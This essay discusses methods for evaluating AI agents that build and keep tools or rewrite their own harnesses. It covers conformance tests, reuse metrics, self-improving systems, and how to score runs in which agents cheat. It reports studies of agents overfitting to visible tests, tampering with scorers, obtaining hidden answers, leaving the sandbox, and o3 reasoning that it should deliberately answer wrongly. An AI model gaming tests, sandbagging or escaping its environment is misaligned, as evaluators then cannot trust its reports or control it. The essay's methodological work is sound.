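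Two of those Sonnet tools scored zero for correctness, even though Python's own libraries can do either job in a line or two. `hmac_sha256` computes a standard signature for a message, and `compute_crc32` computes a standard checksum. Sonnet may have made a mistake, but it seems more likely that the tests required a different format or code for the whole task, such as decoding a file that contains checksums. The benchmark scores a tool against every capability linked to the task that prompted it, so a correct helper could easily fail every test.

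The 215 zeros therefore show that these tools couldn't replace the reference tools when called the way the tests called them. Many probably had faulty logic too, given how few tasks Haiku passed, but the published results don't show how many. It would help to rerun each tool on the input it handled during its session, and to rename the arguments in some reference implementations and check whether they still score 1.00. The 222 tools also aren't independent results, since they come from repeated runs of the same eight sessions.

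### Whether the agent uses its tools

A correct tool adds nothing if the agent doesn't call it, and its use can be counted in more than one way. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) counts a tool as reused *n* times only if it appears in *n* + 1 solutions. By that definition, an agent that runs its decoder on all 200 files in a task hasn't reused it, because all 200 calls belong to one solution. The number of calls within a task helps show whether the tool saved more work there than it took to build, while its appearances in later tasks show whether it was worth keeping.

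Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined two systems whose developers had reported that building libraries of mathematical tools improved accuracy. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, which are small proven statements for use in larger proofs, but only one appeared word for word in two solutions in its published logs. TroVE correctly reused a function three times in 3,201 questions. When the researchers prevented TroVE from reusing functions but kept the number of attempts the same, its accuracy rose on three of the four subjects tested. They attribute the original gains to repeated attempts, voting and self-correction.

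Counting only exact copies might miss some reuse, since a model can adapt an old proof without repeating it. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) also measured "soft" reuse, which includes looser matches, and found little of it in LEGO-Prover except at lenient thresholds.

Those systems ran on models that are now very old, and newer agents do reuse their tools. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) followed two agents through a benchmark of office work. Claude Opus 4.8 made 21 tools, called 19 of them and used 12 again in later tasks. GPT-5.5 made 12, called 10 and reused six. The reused tools had no clear advantage over fresh shell commands. For Opus 4.8, calls to reused tools succeeded 94.0% of the time and fresh shell commands 95.3%. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 83.7% and 88.3%. On tasks where agents used their own tools, the average score was not detectably higher than that of an agent with only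 Bash. These success rates don't measure conformance, because a call can succeed and still return a wrong total.

Agents may also reuse their own tools less over time. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), coding agents worked through chains of related requests, and their reuse of functions they had written earlier fell by 8 to 24 points between the second request and the last. The agents had read those functions, and the instructions kept listing them, so a failure to find the code doesn't explain the drop.

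Combining reuse with task success in one measure can mislead. EvolveTool-Bench counts a reuse as correct if the task passes. One-Shot had 18 correct reuses out of 54, and No-Evolution, which could reuse only the supplied tools, had nine out of 27. Both rates are one third, so the measure seems to reflect task difficulty at least as much as tool quality.

Disabling the tool is a more direct test of whether a result depends on it. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports that coding agents with access to the tests passed them using a throwaway demonstration program, while the library they were supposed to build was unused or missing. One of the study's checks was a no-op ablation, which replaces the code with a version that does nothing. For the till task, the evaluator could swap the decoder for a program that always prints zero and rerun the agent's final commands. If they still produce the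 correct total, they didn't need the decoder.

An agent can also build a useful tool, use it and still fail the task. A small pilot in *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026) gave five models a text puzzle with eight locked doors and a limit of 36 actions. Searching for keys at random takes about 30 actions on average, but an agent that combines the right two parts gets a machine that produces any key, and can finish in 17. Gemini 2.5 Pro built the machine in seven of eight episodes but opened all the doors in only three. Opus 4.8 built it in three and opened all the doors in four, partly by searching at random. Every model that built the machine went on to use it, but between 22% and 43% of all actions made no progress. Eight episodes are too few to rank the models, but they show that a model can build the tool in most episodes and still fail most of them.

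### Stronger models and visible tests

Nobody seems to have published a conformance replay like EvolveTool-Bench's with a leading model from 2026, and Haiku 4.5 is a poor substitute for one. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build working AI agents. Haiku 4.5 scored 0% because it struggled to produce anything usable, while Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7%, Opus 4.8 39.9% and GPT-5.5 11.9%. Building an agent is a bigger job than writing a decoder, but these gaps are a strong reason not to apply the 215 zeros to current models.

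The best models can now match human-built reference systems on some demanding tasks. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) asks agents to build parts of the process for making AI systems, and runs the results on the same hardware as human-built references. Claude Opus 5.5 trained a language model with a perplexity of 12.77, compared with 14.17 for the reference (lower perplexity means the model predicts text more accurately). On a later stage of training, no agent beat the reference, but three performed about as well. A scoring scheme should therefore allow agents to score higher than the reference.

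Agents have become more skilled but still fit their tools to the examples they can see. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes an agent built by DeepSeek-V4-Pro that scored 100 on the visible cases and 28.3 on hidden ones. The models building the agents tailored their work to the visible cases in 14 of 25 runs that asked them to optimise an agent, and in 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered an agent. On one benchmark, two DeepSeek models sorted tasks by keyword and sent each to a prepared set of instructions. This raised their scores by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases but lowered both by about 15 points on the hidden ones.

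The drop from visible to hidden scores isn't enough to prove overfitting, because the hidden cases might simply be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026) handles this by scoring a fixed reference design on both sets and subtracting its drop from the agent's:

excess drop = (agent's visible − hidden score) − (reference's visible − hidden score)

On a concrete building design task, the agents' excess drop (their drop minus the reference's) was 0.107 on the benchmark's reward scale, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.187. About half of this excess was associated with building size, which has more weight in the hidden set. For the till decoder, a reference that passes every test would have no drop, so subtracting it would change nothing. The subtraction matters more for tools with graded results, such as a program that compresses files or plans routes.

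*OWE-Bench* also examines failed attempts at the seven tasks where visible scores were least reliable. In five of those tasks, the main failure was that the agent hadn't tested its work on cases like the hidden ones. One agent asked to speed up a Python interpreter added shortcuts for individual practice programs and measured the interpreter's speed only on those programs. An evaluator could record whether an agent tries its tool on a second and third file before relying on it, since those extra tests would have exposed some of the decoder's faults.

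### When a throwaway tool still counts

The faulty decoder gives the right total if the 200 files contain nothing it misreads. Whether that counts as a success depends on the question the evaluator chose at the start.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable measure | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent get this result? | Task success | The result may owe nothing to the tool |
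| Did the result depend on the tool? | Rerunning with the tool disabled | The agent might have found another way if it had known |
| Would the tool work on new inputs? | Conformance test | A mismatched interface looks like wrong logic |
| Are the tools holding another user back? | Fixed solver with generated and reference tools | A weak solver may fail with both |
| Is the tool worth keeping? | Uses in later tasks, together with conformance | An agent can keep using a faulty tool |

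A throwaway tool that fails conformance tests can still fully demonstrate a capability when the evaluator wants to know what a determined user could do with the agent. That user may need the tool to work only once, for example to get one total from one folder. If a script in a cybersecurity test breaks into one target but works on nothing else, lowering the agent's score for that would understate the danger.

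Conformance matters when somebody will use the tool again without checking the result closely. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a company pipeline in which an agent turns repeated procedures into tools, repairs them using cases with known answers and gives them version numbers before a second agent uses them with customers. An agent that can only write decoders for the files it is given wouldn't be good enough for that job, however many one-off tasks it passes.

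In cases between these, it helps to check what the agent claims about its tool. An agent that reports the correct total and adds that its decoder has only been tested on small sales has done the task and described the tool's limits. An agent that saves the same decoder as a general reader for till files has also solved the task, but the next user may count a month of refunds as sales.

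## Testing agents that keep their tools or rewrite their own harness

An agent that keeps its tools may reuse a faulty decoder it wrote earlier. The till test deletes the sandbox after every run, so a bad decoder can spoil only one result. If the agent keeps its folder, the same decoder can spoil the results of the next fifty tasks, while a good one can reduce the work they take.

Besides scripts, an agent's notes and its edits to the prompts and code of its harness can also survive. How long they last depends on the product. In the harness that *Prime Agent* (2026) describes, for example, entries last for one session unless somebody explicitly asks for them to be global. An evaluator who wants a fresh start has to know where such entries are stored and clear them.

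### Why a single score stops working

An ordinary evaluation treats each task as a separate trial of the same agent. But when an agent keeps its tools between tasks, the agent that attempts task 30 includes whatever it built during the first 29. A sequence of 40 tasks is then closer to one observation of a learner than to 40 observations of a fixed agent, so the evaluator needs several complete sequences to judge how much of the result is luck.

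The order of the files also matters. If the first file comes from a quiet day with no refunds, the agent writes the decoder that ignores the last two bytes of each amount, saves it and may rely on it for weeks. A refund in the first file would make this mistake much less likely, because those bytes would not be zero.

Test material can also reach the agent through the notes it keeps. If the scorer's feedback includes the correct total and the agent writes it down, it may later look up the answer to a similar task instead of working it out. Deleting the affected task from the results doesn't remove what the agent learned from it. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Auto-Harness* that some answers in one of their three sets of tasks had been available too early. They treat the scores on that set as exploratory because later versions of the agent had already learned from the contaminated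 tasks.

Finally, the average over a sequence of tasks can hide what the agent learned. In an invented example, two copies of an agent attempt the same 40 tasks in the same order. One keeps the tools it builds, and the other starts each task without them.

| Tasks | Solved with kept tools | Solved with resets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 11–20 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 21–30 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
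| 31–40 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| All 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Both copies score 50%. The first falls behind early, while it spends its budget on building, and is ahead by the end. Someone with a thousand more tasks of this kind would care mainly about the last row of ten. But a difference of two tasks in ten has a margin of error of about 42 percentage points, so one sequence isn't enough to show which copy is better by the end. Twenty independent sequences would reduce the margin to about nine points.

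An agent's performance can also decline as it changes itself. Liu and colleagues tested a configuration adapted from a system called SkillOS on a series of prediction markets. Over the whole series it got 21.4% right, almost the same as the 22.2% of an agent that never changed. But it went from 19.6 points ahead of that agent in an early stage to 20.7 points behind in a later one. By then, its stored instructions had more than doubled and it had nearly stopped answering.

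### Controls for an agent that learns

The evaluator first splits the tasks into a build set, which the agent may learn from, and a test set. For the till task, the test set could include files for new days from tills the agent has already seen, and files from tills it hasn't. The first group tests whether the agent reuses its decoders, and the second tests whether it has learned anything general about decoding.

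Several conditions on the test set then separate the possible reasons for a good score.

| Condition | What the agent has on the test tasks | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Nothing from earlier tasks | The starting point |
| Frozen library | Everything it saved on the build tasks, with no further changes | Whether what it saved helps on new tasks |
| Continued updating | The same library, which it may go on changing | The value of learning on the job, plus any leaks |
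| Raw records | Records of the build tasks, but no tools or notes made from them | Whether turning experience into tools added anything |
| Equal spending | Nothing saved, but extra attempts worth the cost of building | Whether retries would have been a better use of the money |

Rerunning the build tasks with the finished library is also worthwhile. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) treats retention as a separate property to test, meaning that whatever the agent could do reliably before an update should still work after it.

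The evaluator can check for order effects cheaply by dividing the build tasks into four blocks and running them in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so that each block appears once in each position. This doesn't balance which block follows which (B comes right after A in three of the four orders), so random orders are better if there is money for more runs. Shuffling forecasting questions would be a mistake because a later question can reveal the answer to an earlier one.

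The cost of building belongs in the result:

cost per task = building cost ÷ number of tasks served + running cost per task

A library that costs $1,000 to build adds $10 per task if it is used for 100 tasks, but only $0.10 per task if it is used for 10,000. An evaluator who reports the cost per task therefore has to state how many tasks the library will serve.

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses much of this design. It has 180 tasks in six environments, such as code modification and data processing. Each environment has five families of six tasks that share an underlying procedure. The agent learns from three tasks in each family, and after an attempt a separate model call may write or revise a "skill", which is a set of instructions that can come with scripts and reference files. The harness then freezes the skill library. The three test tasks in each family hide the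 procedure in a broader request, include a tempting shortcut that passes shallow checks, or require several skills at once. Lei and colleagues also replay the learning tasks, compare against agents with no skills and agents with raw records, and start a new library for each environment. However, the learning tasks in a family always run from the basic case to its variants, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the effect of task order.

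### Agents that rewrite their harness before the test

Some systems do all their learning in advance. The idea goes back to the Gödel Machine of 2003, which Ren and colleagues describe as a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove mathematically that the change will improve its expected results. Nobody can produce such proofs for a coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one as a parent, has it edit its own code, and runs the child on coding tasks. Working children join the archive, including some that score worse than their parents, so the search can return to a branch that looked unpromising at first.

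The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) also edit their own harnesses and check the changes on benchmarks. Xia and colleagues compared their Live-SWE-agent with all three on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Live-SWE-agent does no learning in advance and makes its tools while it works on each bug.

| System | Tasks solved | Hours of learning in advance |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Listed as "infinite loop" |
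| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 512 |
| Live-SWE-agent | 65.0% | 0 |

One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000. That is $44 per task when spread over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, while Live-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs an average of $0.68 per task to run. Spread over 100,000 tasks, the $22,000 comes to $0.22 per task, so a cost that is prohibitive for a benchmark could be trivial for a large company.

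The scores are much weaker evidence than the costs. The percentages correspond to 30, 32, 34 and 39 of the 60 tasks, and even the 15-point gap between the lowest and highest has an unpaired margin of error of about 17 points. Xia and colleagues took the other systems' figures from earlier work, so the models and budgets may differ. On the full benchmark, Live-SWE-agent's score varied by 14 points depending on the model. The comparison also lacks a plain agent tested on the same 60 tasks, so we can't tell how much any of the four systems gained by changing itself.

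Here too, a system could be tuned on the test tasks if any of the 60 guided its search. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes a safer setup in which a model can rewrite its harness and its strategy for rewriting it, but can't change the outermost layer of code, the scoring signals, or the split between build and test tasks.

### Held-out tasks are not enough

Even on a clean test set, a higher score may come only from extra attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent fixes a bug 40% of the time and can tell from the project's tests whether it has succeeded. A search that rewrites the harness to make three attempts would raise its score to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, if the attempts are independent. The gain would carry over fully to new tasks, but the agent would have learned only to retry. The evaluator could have got the same result by giving the original agent three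 attempts.

Spending more computation at the time of use, as in this example, is called test-time scaling. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares it with automatic harness rewriting, giving both the same feedback and budget. According to Zhou, the rewritten harnesses may do no better than simple test-time scaling and can overfit severely. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gain from a rewritten harness into overfitting, test-time scaling and a remainder, which is an upper limit on the gain that might generalise. Overfitting or test-time scaling explained a large share of the gain in many of its settings.

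*Self-Harness* (2026) has the best evidence on the other side. With the tools and budget fixed, its harnesses improved on both the build tasks and the held-out tasks for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The model GLM-5 rose from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, which is far too large a gain to be luck. However, the system accepts an edit only if it passes a check for regressions, and the description suggests that this check uses both sets of tasks. If so, the held-out tasks influenced which harness was selected, and a third set would give a cleaner estimate.

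### Continual Harness

Other systems change themselves while they work. Continual Harness lets an agent save facts, write reusable Python routines and set up sub-agents. A separate model call regularly rereads the record of the run and revises all of these, along with the agent's prompt, without restarting it. Its developers first tested it on two Pokémon games. The agent started with no memory or ready-made tools and got through the early and middle stages about as efficiently as one with a hand-built harness.

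In *Continual Harness*, Feng, Karten and colleagues (2026) then ran it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They compared it with Hermes, another agent that can save skills, using the same model.

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, relative to a person | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |

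Hermes finished more levels but scored less than half as much, because the benchmark scores each level by squaring the ratio of human actions to agent actions. An agent that takes 1.48 times as many actions as a human earns about 46% for the level, and one that takes 15.3 times as many earns 0.4%.

The stopping rules exaggerate part of the contrast. Continual Harness had to abandon a game once it used five times the human number of actions on a level, while Hermes could go on for 10,000 actions. So Continual Harness couldn't have recorded a level at 15 times the human count, and some of Hermes's cost probably came from play that Continual Harness's rules would have cut off. The difference in score is harder to explain by the stopping rules, since levels that take more than five times the human count earn less than 4% each, but each game was run only once.

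Feng and colleagues credit saved skills, which produced 62% of the actions in Continual Harness. Hermes repeatedly rewrote similar programs and used only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls (0.07%) to save anything. The explanation is plausible, but frequent use doesn't prove that the skills helped. When the Duke group deleted GPT-5.5's saved scripts on the same games but left it a full log, its score barely changed. Continual Harness needs the same test, but Feng and colleagues don't report a run in which the agent can write routines and loses them after each use.

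### Adaptive Auto-Harness

Liu and colleagues studied longer streams of separate tasks, consisting of prediction markets, security challenges and forecasts of events. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 periodically updated the harness. In their full system, one role looks for recurring failures, and separate groups of roles investigate the causes, build changes and check those changes. They also adapted five earlier systems to the same framework and ran a Sonnet agent that was never updated on the same tasks.

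The full system solved 50.2% of the security challenges, compared with 37.2% for the unchanging agent. On the markets, it got 80.9% right, compared with 22.2%.

Much of the second gain may have come from trading more often. The score counts a skipped market as wrong, and the unchanging agent traded in only 31.5% of them. It was right in about 70% of its trades, so at that rate it would have scored about 69% if it had traded as often as the full system. That would account for 47 of the 59 points, although the skipped markets may have been harder. One line in the prompt might have made the agent trade more, which by METR's test would make this a spurious failure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared their system with a plain model that always answers. They did compare it with a policy of following the market's favourite, which scored 72.0%, so the system was doing more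 than following the market.

The study's results over time are more valuable. Stored instructions grew in all 16 runs that Liu and colleagues tracked, but four of those runs did worse overall than the agent that never changed. One configuration, adapted from the A-Evolve system, started 2.5 points behind on the security challenges and ended 23 points ahead, so an evaluator who stopped early would have missed the improvement.

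Liu and colleagues also froze some harnesses partway through and compared them with versions that kept learning. The frozen ones fell further behind as the new tasks became less like the old ones (a correlation of −0.53). A frozen-library score may therefore understate the performance of an agent that keeps learning in use, so evaluators of such agents should report results for both conditions. The exact numbers are less certain, because each configuration was run only once, with the tasks in one order. The full cost of updating the harnesses isn't available.

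### Models too weak to benefit

An agent gains from updating its own harness only if it can write good updates and use them. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) tested these abilities separately by having one model write the updates and another do the tasks. Across seven models and three benchmarks, the quality of the updates hardly depended on which model wrote them. Updates from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, helped about as much as those from Claude Opus 4.6.

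Using the updates was harder. Weak models gained little because they failed to call up the relevant material or didn't follow it faithfully. The benefit didn't rise steadily with ability, so an evaluator can't assume the strongest model will gain most. Feng and colleagues also say Continual Harness works best with strong models. Zhou found no improvement on an environment based on the dungeon game NetHack, which was too hard for the model he used, though the same method added 15 to 39 points on four easier games.

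These results suggest an inexpensive check for when a model gains nothing from its own library. The evaluator can swap that model's library with one built by a stronger model. If the weaker model still gains nothing but the stronger model benefits from the weaker model's library, the tools were probably fine and the weaker model couldn't use them.

### Do kept tools only add capability?

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of attacks on such agents, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn of a "capability ratchet". They argue that once a dangerous tool enters the library and proves useful, it persists through every later generation and the change is irreversible. If they are right, the agent would always be more capable than its last test score indicated.

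The warning is a sensible default for security, since nothing removes a useful tool automatically, but it is too strong as a description of how agents develop. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that a library that grows without limits becomes harder to search and lowers performance, and the system it describes discards tools that are rarely used or often fail. *Prime Agent* keeps numbered versions of its harness so that a user can go back to an earlier one. An agent can also get worse while a tool stays in its library, as happened with the SkillOS configuration.

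Two benchmarks test more directly whether kept material helps. Both study skills, which are often mostly written advice, so their results may not carry over fully to libraries of code. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that skills curated by people raised success by an average of 16.6 percentage points across 18 combinations of model and harness, and all 18 gained. Skills that the models wrote for themselves did much worse. According to *SoK* (2026), which summarises an earlier version of the benchmark, they lowered success by 1.3 points on average. Even the curated skills hurt on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points, and the worst damage came where the model already did well and the skill gave it conflicting advice. (The two averages come from different sets of tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) counts 79 tasks in common between the current 87 and an earlier set of 86, and some of those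 have changed.)

The −1.3 comes from a harsh test of self-made skills, because the models had to write them before attempting the task. SkillEvolBench lets the agent learn from experience first. The next table shows results for Claude models in Claude Code that started with a basic skill written with human help and revised it after every learning task. Each percentage covers 90 tasks.

| Model | Learning tasks: no skills → replay with final library | New tasks: no skills → frozen library |
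|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.9% → 46.7% | 37.8% → 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% → 44.4% | 32.2% → 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.8% → 44.4% | 38.9% → 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% → 38.9% | 35.6% → 33.3% |

Replay scores improved by an average of 3.6 points and scores on new tasks by about half a point. The unpaired margin on each change is about 14 points, so chance alone could produce any one of them. Lei and colleagues similarly conclude, across all ten model configurations, including those that wrote their skills from scratch, that gains on the learning tasks often failed to carry over and that writing more skills sometimes just added clutter. Agents with the raw records of earlier tasks frequently did better than agents with skills made from those records. The Duke group's result with a full log is consistent with this.

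Keeping tools can help, do nothing or cause harm, and the models in these studies are no longer the strongest. These mixed results offer little reassurance to an evaluator worried about danger. A determined user can save every version of the harness and go back to whichever worked best, keeping the gains even if the agent's later changes make it worse. To test for danger, the evaluator should also save each version, choose the one that does best on the build tasks and run it on the test set, because the last version may perform much worse than an earlier one.

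## Scoring runs in which the agent changed the test

Whichever version of an agent the evaluator chooses, the agent may have changed the test during some runs. Most changes are ordinary work, so the evaluator has to identify those that make a success meaningless and then decide how to score those runs.

### Five kinds of change

| Kind of change | In the till task | Test | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
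| Useful preparation | The agent installs a package or writes a decoder | Would someone who only wanted the sales total welcome the change? | The agent saves totals it computed and reads them back later |
| Harmless side effect | It leaves temporary files behind | Restore the environment and score the same answer again. Is the verdict the same, and did the change leave other runs alone? | A leftover process slows down the next run |
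| Accidental shortcut | It finds the expected total in a folder the evaluator forgot to clear | Remove the shortcut. Does the agent still succeed? | It finds part of the file format described in a stray comment |
| Tampering with the scorer | It alters the expected total or the code that checks it | Score the original answer with a clean copy of the scorer. Could the agent's change have affected the verdict? | It corrects a real mistake in a test it had permission to edit |
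| Leaving the permitted environment | It contacts a machine outside the sandbox | Do the gateway's logs show contact with anything that isn't on the permitted list? | It uses a permitted service for something the evaluator never considered |

A run can belong in several rows. The last row applies whether or not the score changed, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face couldn't have raised their scores by doing so. A failed attempt to alter the scorer is also recorded, although it doesn't change the score.

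How to score a run that used saved totals depends on where the totals came from and what the task measures. If the agent decodes each file once, stores the 200 daily totals and adds them up at the end, it has done the work, and storing the totals is good preparation. If the totals carry over into a second run, that run's success isn't new evidence that the agent can decode files. If the task measures how fast the agent's program runs, and the program looks up stored answers for the test files, the agent has taken a shortcut. Changing a few sales in the files and rerunning the program will usually show which case applies, because a program that relies on stored answers will return the old total instead of the new one.

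METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. This covers accidental shortcuts, successful tampering and any departure from the permitted environment that helps the score. A total copied from a folder is no evidence that the agent decoded anything, whatever the instructions said. The instructions do matter when judging the agent's behaviour, and "cheating" may seem harsh for an agent that read a file nobody had told it to avoid.

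### Three scoring rules

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It succeeds honestly in 50, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. The evaluator can count the cheating runs as failures, which gives 50%, or as successes, which gives 70%. Discarding them leaves 50 successes in 80 runs, or 62.5%.

Each rule makes a different assumption about what would have happened without the shortcut. If *q* is the share of the cheating runs that would have succeeded honestly, then

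score = (honest successes + *q* × cheating runs) ÷ all runs

Counting cheating as failure sets *q* to 0. This is a sensible lower limit, but it underrates an agent that could have done the task and took the shortcut because it was quicker. Counting cheating as success sets *q* to 1, as if the agent had never needed the shortcut. Discarding the runs sets *q* to 50/80, the success rate in the other runs. That would be reasonable if the agent cheated at random. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the discarded runs are the hard ones, and the remaining runs overstate the agent's ability.

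### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in its ReAct harness. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR's estimates under the three rules differ greatly.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
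|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The lowest would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest is nearly seven working weeks, which METR says is well beyond the range where its tasks give reliable results. The interval for discarded runs extends up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

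The intervals also leave out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of scoring rule, because each one assumes a particular rule is right. Quoting only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would therefore make the estimate look much more certain than it is.

A time horizon is especially sensitive to this choice because of how METR calculates it. As *How to game the METR plot* explains, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the successes and failures. With *t* as the length of a task, *h* as the time horizon and β as the steepness of the curve, it can be written as

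chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

In an invented example, an agent solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 8.5 hours. If the agent instead solves 60% of the 16-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at about 50 hours, far longer than any task in the test. With five 16-hour tasks, one more success raises the score from 40% to 60%. METR was in a similar situation, since only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

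Discarding runs makes the shortage worse. In Sol's case, it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain the very wide interval.

Even without cheating, models this strong are hard to measure, because setting an upper limit on a model's ability requires some tasks that it can't do (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, and its estimated time horizon of about 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added tasks that take people far longer (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). A few disputed runs should then move the estimate less, provided the new tasks have few shortcuts of their own.

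METR still had to reach a judgement about Sol. It concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This is plausible but not very strong evidence. The scores came from the developer, the same model could have cheated on those benchmarks too, and an argument from the trend will miss a model that breaks it. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

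### Closing the shortcut and running again

The evaluator can measure *q* by removing the shortcut and rerunning the tasks on which the agent cheated. If the agent succeeds on six of the 20 such tasks in the invented example, *q* is 30% and the score is 56%, which none of the three rules would have given. Chance variation in those 20 reruns alone could put the score anywhere from about 52% to 61%, so it may be worth running each task several times.

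Rerunning only the cheating runs can still inflate the agent's score, because it gets a second try at tasks where it got stuck. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving any task honestly on each attempt, and cheats whenever it can't. In 100 runs, it succeeds honestly in 40 and cheats in 60. If the evaluator reruns those 60 from the start, about 24 succeed, which gives a score of 64% even though the agent's true success rate is 40%.

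To avoid this, the evaluator can rerun every attempt at the affected tasks, including the honest successes and failures, and use only the new results. Alternatively, the evaluator can go back to a saved copy of the run from just before the cheating started, close the shortcut and let the agent continue with the rest of its budget. This requires less rerunning, but it may be unfair to an agent that had used much of its budget looking for the shortcut. It also requires saved copies of the environment and someone to identify when the cheating started.

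The evaluator should check the new runs as carefully as the old ones, since the agent may find another shortcut. The evaluator should also close the original shortcut rather than only warn against it in the prompt. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat, so a warning may well reduce cheating, but the evaluator will still have to decide how to score the runs in which the agent ignores it.

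Some tasks are so easy to exploit that they can't be repaired. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to reward-hack (an agent could get the points without doing the work). The same revision raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Removing an exploitable task is better than scoring it badly, but if most of these tasks are long, the suite loses the tasks it most needs.

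### What the logs can show

All of this requires knowing which runs involved cheating, which a list of passes and failures doesn't show. In a May 2026 paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators can't credibly test agents without systematically examining each run's inputs, actions and outputs. They collected cases from several research groups in which the score was wrong, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

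Some agents scored too high because they looked up answers or altered the scoring code. Another was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's code, but it read the accompanying text files instead. Other scores were inflated for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. Kapoor and colleagues found through automated log analysis that one of their harnesses for airline customer service leaked data, which invalidated its results. They had to exclude that harness after spending a significant amount on the runs.

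Other scores were too low. According to Kirgis and colleagues, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, the scorer required too close a match with the expected numbers and understated Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. Models sometimes refuse a task, which the scorer records as a failure. OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

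The figure for tool errors may include errors that did not cause a failure, since an agent can recover from an error and then fail for some other reason. Almost every SciCode run described earlier contained a failed tool call. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment, such as fixing the tool and running the task again. But even if only a fraction of these errors caused failures, an evaluator who checks the logs only for cheating will correct scores that are too high and miss those that are too low.

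Better benchmarks would reduce the need for this reading. Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle but argue that evaluators can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more inventive. METR's experience supports their argument, since it had revised its suite to deal with such problems only five months before it tested Sol.

### Scanners and human reviewers

Kapoor and colleagues' 21,730 runs came to 2.5 billion tokens, far more than people can read. A language model can flag suspicious transcripts, and people can check some of its decisions.

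Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading some transcripts, and gradually refining the question into written conditions. For the till task, "Did the agent obtain the expected total from anywhere other than the 200 files?" is a better question than "Did the agent cheat?", which is too vague. As with transcripts of tool use, the evaluator then checks the scanner's labels against human labels. The scanner also needs the full instructions that the agent received, because they determine which actions broke a rule.

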